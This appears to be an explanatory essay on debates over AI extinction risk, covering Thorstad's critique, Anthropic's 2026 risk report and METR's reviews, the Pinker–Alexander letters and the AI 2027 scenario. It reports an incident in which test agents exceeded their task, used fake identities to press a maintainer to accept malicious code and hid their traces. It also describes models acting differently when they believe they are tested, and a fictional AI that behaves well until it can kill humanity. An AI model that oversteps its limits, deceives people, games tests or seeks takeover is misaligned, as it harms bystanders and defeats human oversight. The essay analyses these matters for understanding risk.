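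Thorstad likes to receive his salary because money would help him with many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and fairness. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. Anyone arguing that AI would take power from everyone because power is useful must also show that AI systems would care very little about what happens to people.

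Thorstad grants that AI systems will probably have slightly wrong goals. A system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a goal has to be wrong in a particular way. For example, a system might value human control at a million points and each new computer at one point, with no upper limit. It would leave people in charge as long as taking over would gain it fewer than a million computers, and turn against them once it could gain more. A system that stopped caring about computers after the first thousand would never turn against them. The counting argument can't show which kind of system training will produce.

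The theorem doesn't fill this gap either. It defines power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too. Thorstad also mentions the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that getting rid of humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

One of his objections changes the number of states. It replaces the single off state in the example above with ten harmless ones, in which the program counts sheep in ten different ways and can never return. There are now 13 final states, and the same arithmetic makes counting sheep the best choice in 77 per cent of the arrangements. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. If a sensible program would treat all ten as much the same as being off, the number of states was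 never a good guide. Belrose and Pope found another form of this problem in counting goals.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that modern AI systems are unlikely to have seriously harmful goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why that would be wrong. He takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would act on human values, not that it would understand them, and asking a model what it would do is a poor test of how it would act.

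### A model that attacked a real software project

Events in 2026 provided a better test. In late July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They traced it to an AI agent and shut down all related tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what the agent had been doing.

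AISI set seven models a hacking exercise, to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

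In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

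The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible without going outside the simulated network, but in others the agent had everything it needed and still went beyond its assigned task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training.

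Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations to test a possible defence of the model, that it thought the people were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test didn't make it attack less (AISI, 2026). The researchers found similar, though less marked, results in models from other companies.

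This is direct evidence against relying on a model's statements about right and wrong, as Thorstad did with GPT-4o. It also supports two parts of the book's argument. First, Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to be honest, yet in these tests it behaved in a way that Anthropic calls "a severe form of dishonesty". Second, it treated accounts, helpers and concealment as means to an unrelated end, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. In Thorstad's terms, an AI system sought a kind of power and did not merely have a use for it.

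The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the book's argument. The agents were trying to finish the task AISI had set them, and nothing suggests that they had a secret goal. They didn't try to break into AISI's other systems or seek control over anyone beyond what the exercise seemed to require. Anthropic investigated other incidents in September, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. It describes the problem as recklessness in narrow pursuit of a task, combined with a habit of ignoring evidence that the internet was real. A reckless superintelligence could still be catastrophic, but recklessness differs from the alien desires that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and developers can see it and train against it.

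People also got a second try, which AISI used to tighten its controls on internet access and start building a way to monitor tests as they run. This is the kind of learning from failure that Christiano expected. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it was possible only because the model was weak enough for one careful maintainer to stop it. There is also some doubt about how much developers have learned. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in situations that don't look like tests.

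### Why catastrophic risk was low in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. According to the report, the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, they were very unlikely to have severe faults that affected all their behaviour, and monitoring would probably catch lesser faults before they did catastrophic harm. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow.

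METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

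The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Under those terms, criticism of the company is more believable than praise.

Their finding counts against anyone who thinks the models of 2026 were already close to killing everyone. It is less reassuring about later models. If weak abilities are the main protection, that protection shrinks with every improvement, and the outcome then depends on the models' goals. The review supports the book's first step about those goals, because even the company that trained the models couldn't show convincingly what they would do. It leaves the second step open, because Yudkowsky and Soares need bad goals to be almost inevitable, and failing to rule out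 bad goals is much weaker evidence than finding them.

How long the protection will last depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. METR examined this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), with much greater access to Anthropic's private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Christiano expected AI to accelerate work on both alignment and capabilities, which would give researchers better tools when they needed them. He didn't think this would solve the problem by itself, and a faster pace would also leave people less time to learn from incidents like the one in July.

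## The 2026 exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, agrees with the rationalists about most things except the risk of human extinction. His 2021 book *Rationality* teaches general readers Bayes' rule and the conjunction fallacy, and he supports effective altruism, at least in its original form. But he calls most accounts of AI wiping out humanity preposterous, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky much more than Christiano does. In the autumn of 2026, he and Scott Alexander argued about this in public letters. Both know the research on cognitive bias well, so their disagreement can't come from ignorance of it.

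### From praise to open letters

Pinker had long admired Alexander's writing. In a social media post, *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, Pinker (2021) ranked it above 99 per cent of opinion pieces in the mainstream press. Alexander had once defended reading Pinker to people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over AI. In a passage on *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, Alexander called him "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and advised readers to judge the ideas one at a time.

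By 20 September 2026, Alexander was less relaxed. He wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. He also accused Pinker of claiming, or repeating others' claims, that rationalists fear AI only because they are male and that their unconventional lives are a reason not to trust them.

Pinker refused six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he apologised for any offence, denied ever insulting Alexander, and said that calling an idea preposterous isn't an attack on the person who holds it. He thinks formal debates are a spectator sport that reduces a complicated subject to two sides and rewards clever put-downs, and that the vote depends partly on who chose to attend. He likes bets, but thinks people should bet on predictions they can check, not on which speaker an audience prefers.

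On 6 October, Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one anyway because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and hoped to make him defend it line by line. He then answered Pinker's arguments one by one. Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November and made his case again on the 27th on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). Alexander does not appear to have replied by early December.

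### Pinker's earlier case against the fear

Pinker first set out his objections at length in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book on human progress. He argued that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a goal and doesn't include wanting anything in particular, such as power. People assume the two go together because evolution produced both in humans. He also argued that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, so faster computing alone won't produce it.

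Pinker also argued that the "drumbeat of doom" does harm. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to concentrate on looking after themselves and their loved ones. He inferred that constant warnings make people give up on solving problems. The survey can't establish this, since gloomy people may be more likely to agree with both statements. A warning can also be correct even if it discourages people.

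*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) accepted Pinker's worry about wasting resources but said that it begged the question, because money spent on AI safety is wasted only if the risk is negligible, which Pinker had to show separately. Past false alarms don't show this, because a later alarm could still be correct. Émile Torres, then still a longtermist, traced some of the quotations in Pinker's chapter on existential threats to their sources and found that Pinker had taken them out of context. On the EA Forum, a reader of *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* praised this work but still thought Pinker was "(mostly) on our side".

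The argument resumed in June 2022 on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had helped Pinker with a few paragraphs of the book and praised it in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. The participants debated whether larger versions of GPT-3, then a leading language model, would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker, Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

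Pinker also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of the Alignment Forum's copy of the debate answered that he seemed unaware of instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a lust. They also wondered whether he had come across the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

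In 2018 Pinker said something very close to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that goals don't follow from intelligence. He and the rationalists share this premise, but he stresses that a clever machine needn't pursue power, while they stress that it needn't pursue what is good for people either. Neither point settles what goals a system will have after a company has trained it.

In a statement posted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker went further and blamed a habit of thought that people worried about AI share with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. In his view, they begin with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from them, adding "one dubious assumption after another", without learning enough from psychology, evolutionary biology or the history of technology. The blog's host called this harsh but not far from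 his own opinion. Pinker's argument uses the conjunction fallacy against the rationalists, an objection Carlsmith had already tried to meet by giving each of his premises a probability.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Pinker first argues in his 2026 letter that stories of AI doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on a single scale and extend it to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It is also limited by what it knows about the world, and much of that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment.

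Pinker's view of intelligence fits his own research. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) connects it to his long study of English verbs. On Pinker's account, speakers produce "walked" by applying a rule and "sang" by remembering it, so even the past tense takes two mechanisms. This work would naturally lead him to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity.

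In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) makes a similar complaint without relying on Pinker's psychology. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring admitted that intelligence, as the new tests measured it, meant the ability to do well on an intelligence test. When the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected expert definitions many decades later, they found about 70, and no two quite agreed. Brock concludes that no one has yet justified speaking of intelligence in amounts.

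People can rank things without being able to measure them. Geologists order minerals by which one scratches which, without needing to know how much harder a diamond is than quartz. Similarly, one AI system is more capable than another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. GPT-6 is more capable than GPT-3 in nearly this sense, and Alexander's first step requires nothing stronger, let alone omniscience.

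A language model may prove theorems that no human could and then fail at something a child finds easy, so neither is better at everything. Pinker is right that AI therefore won't become "smarter than humans" on a particular day, but the danger doesn't depend on that. To take control from people, an AI system would only have to beat them at the tasks that taking control requires. Carlsmith worded his first premise this way, in terms of AI beating the best humans at tasks that bring power.

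### The argument from successive models

Alexander replies mainly by extrapolation, arguing that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He adds that Pinker has expected progress to stop at nearly every stage, starting with GPT-2 in 2019.

Alexander's clearest example comes from the 2022 debate. Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't correctly count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the problem. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt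 it will improve exponentially". Alexander responded with a graph of how AI had improved since.

He is right about the trophies, but the second quotation is harder to judge. Someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect some improvement, and whether growth is exponential depends on the measure. METR reported in 2025 that the length of software task a model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years, which is exponential growth. A percentage score on an exam can't grow that way for long, since it stops at 100. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, there is no fact about whether intelligence grew exponentially. That supports Pinker's general view, but it also makes his forecast impossible to check.

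Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually. He says that nobody has a convincing argument for where, and in particular no reason to put the limit just below human ability. The mathematics of levelling off is on his side here. Suppose an ability starts at 1, roughly doubles each year at first and can never exceed a ceiling L. On the standard S-shaped curve, its level after t years is

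L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ)

After three years the level is 7.5 if the ceiling is 100 and 7.9 if it is 1,000. Real measurements are far too noisy to reveal so small a difference. After ten years the levels are 91 and 506. Data from the early years alone can't show which curve AI is on, so they support neither a sceptic's prediction of a stall nor a believer's claim that AI will go far beyond people.

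### General ability in animals and machines

Alexander's second reply is that intelligence behaves like a quantity whether or not anyone can define it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. In the simplest version, a person's score on test i is

aᵢ × g + eᵢ

where aᵢ measures how strongly the test reflects general ability and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that test. If all the scores are on the same standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their a's. Tests with values of 0.8 and 0.6 would correlate at 0.48.

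Alexander notes that Pinker has written well about *g* in humans. Because *g* might still be peculiar to our species, Alexander cites studies of rats, primates and birds, and suggests that general ability may depend on something as basic as the number of neurons. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared primate species by how often scientists had reported them using tools, inventing new behaviour and learning from each other, among other things. Species that ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the rest. The bird evidence is weaker because Evan MacLean and his colleagues tested 36 species on only two tasks, both designed to measure self-control, which is little evidence of whether many different abilities go together.

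Even a strong general factor wouldn't refute Pinker, because a collection of separate mechanisms can produce one. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916. Imagine a mind with a great many independent abilities of equal importance. One test draws on a random fraction p of them and another test draws on a random fraction q. The expected correlation between the two scores is then

√(p × q)

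If each test uses half of the abilities, the correlation between two tests is 0.5, even though no general ability exists. The scores correlate only because the tests use some of the same abilities.

Alexander says AI shows the same pattern. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. But he compares models across generations, from GPT-2 to GPT-6, which exaggerates the link between skills. Later models had more data and computing power, so any two skills that improved over those years would look connected, much as height and vocabulary do in growing children. Comparing models of the same age and cost would better test whether a model that is better at one skill tends to be better at the others.

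The cause hardly matters for a forecast, though. If developers keep making models larger and training them on more things, and most abilities keep rising as a result, the next model will be better at most tasks whether it has one general ability or ten thousand small ones. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, a write-up of an email discussion that also touched on *g*, Hanania offers a different argument for Pinker's side, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If so, AI could keep improving on every test while gaining less and less real power from each improvement.

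### What AI had done by late 2026

In 2022, sceptics had illustrated the limits of AI with an example about two trophies and one trophy. Alexander's letter mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

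Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong on the narrow question of whether AI would keep improving. AI progress in mathematics clearly doesn't stop just below human level.

These results are a much weaker test of Pinker's point about knowledge. A proof needs no observations of the world, and a computer can check every step of it. Someone who designs a drug or a weapon has to test it, which takes materials, equipment and time. In Luuk's simulation, slow tests held back even a perfect learner. Pinker may well be right that a system can't learn everything it would need to know by reasoning alone. But this limits how fast AI could become dangerous more than whether it could, since a system with access to laboratories could run experiments as people do.

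Alexander's reply has a second gap. "AI will keep getting more capable" and "a more capable AI would kill us" are separate claims, and successive GPT models are evidence mainly for the first. A sceptic might give AI an even chance of becoming far more capable than people, and a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does, which makes the overall risk 1 per cent. If the proofs of 2026 convince him that the first step is certain, his estimate rises to 2 per cent. A believer who gives the two steps 90 and 28 per cent puts the overall risk at about 25 per cent, which is still about twelve times the sceptic's estimate. FRI's forecasters remained divided in much the same way when asked to assume that very powerful AI was coming.

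People who follow the technology closely sometimes conflate the claims. *AI #195* (2026), the previous issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, says that AI capable of all remote work, or of overthrowing governments, might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue. That forecast is about ability. Whether such a system would try to overthrow anyone depends on its goals. The best recent evidence about goals is the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, in which Mythos 5 deceived real people to finish a task. The incident counts against Pinker's assumption that a tool without a lust for power won't seize any, but the behavior is still far from that of a system that wants people dead.

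### *AI 2027*

Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with a quotation from *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the project, and Alexander co-wrote the scenario.

In the story, a leading American company uses AI to speed up its own research. It finds signs that its newest system is working against it, while a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down, replaces the system with a safer one, and humanity survives. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going, and the AI behaves well for as long as it needs to. Diseases disappear, poverty ends, and the Dow Jones passes one million, about 20 times its value when Pinker was writing. The AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, it decides that people are in the way,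 infects nearly everyone with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, and sets them off with a chemical spray, after which drones kill the survivors.

Pinker notes that 2027 was only about six weeks away. He also reports that when the authors published, 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year" and their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecaster's most likely year and median year can be far apart. She might give 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 each to 2029 and 2030, and the remaining 45 to later years. Her most likely year is then 2027, but her median is 2030, and she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that 2027 is wrong.

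The dangerous systems also arrive in 2027 in the story, while the killing comes three years later. If 2027 passes without such systems, that will count only slightly against the authors, because their median was later than 2027, so they already thought this outcome more likely than not.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so Pinker can fairly hold him to it. But someone can find such a detailed story very improbable and still think AI might well kill everyone in another way or another decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, focuses on the date, responding to Jacob Coxon's warning on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought Coxon's account of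 what people inside AI companies believe was worth hearing, but he treated some of Coxon's other claims as speculation.

### Alexander's numbers

Pinker gives Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI will exterminate humanity as between one in five and one in three. He says this is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, according to a prediction market. The two figures come from separate essays, and one in three was Alexander's estimate before FRI's tournament. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in which the novelist referees the dispute, puts Alexander's estimate at 25 to 30 percent. The differences between these figures are small for an estimate of this kind.

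According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points". The phrase fits the essay with the 17.42 per cent estimate better than it fits Alexander, who uses round fractions. Pinker's underlying criticism is that only a feeling supports the number, which Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2024. This criticism is also a problem for Pinker, because calling a scenario preposterous means giving it a very low probability, and he, like Alexander, has no past cases of superintelligence to count.

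### Where they agree and where they divide

Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Pinker writes in his letter, "The dangers of AI are real". As Robbins reads them, neither wants to ban AI, though Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research doesn't succeed. Both also think bets and calculation have a place in settling disputes. The table lists their differences as Robbins reports them.

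| Subject | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | A mechanism | Something AI can have significantly more of than humans |
| AI's need for chips and electricity that people supply | Insurance against disaster | People will hand over the power |
| Regulation | A list of safeguards that includes liability and payment for harm | Limits on computing power |
| Whether AI might suffer | Calls the concern "depraved" | Points to a "pain vector" inside a model, and compares doubters to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic |

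Robbins's Rand scores the exchange two and a half to one for Pinker and says the only real disagreement is about the nature of the machine. The letters begin with that question, but Pinker could accept everything Alexander says about GPT-9 and still expect people to remain in charge of it. They disagree about the premise in the table's second row, which is whether people will keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Pinker thinks they will, and Alexander thinks they may well lose control or give it away.

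The safeguard Pinker describes is real for now, since AI systems need power stations and people can shut those down. It works only if people notice the danger in time and are willing to give up what the system does for them. Companies have so far given AI more freedom to act as it improved. The AI in *AI 2027* exploits this by waiting until it is running the factories, when nobody wants to switch it off.
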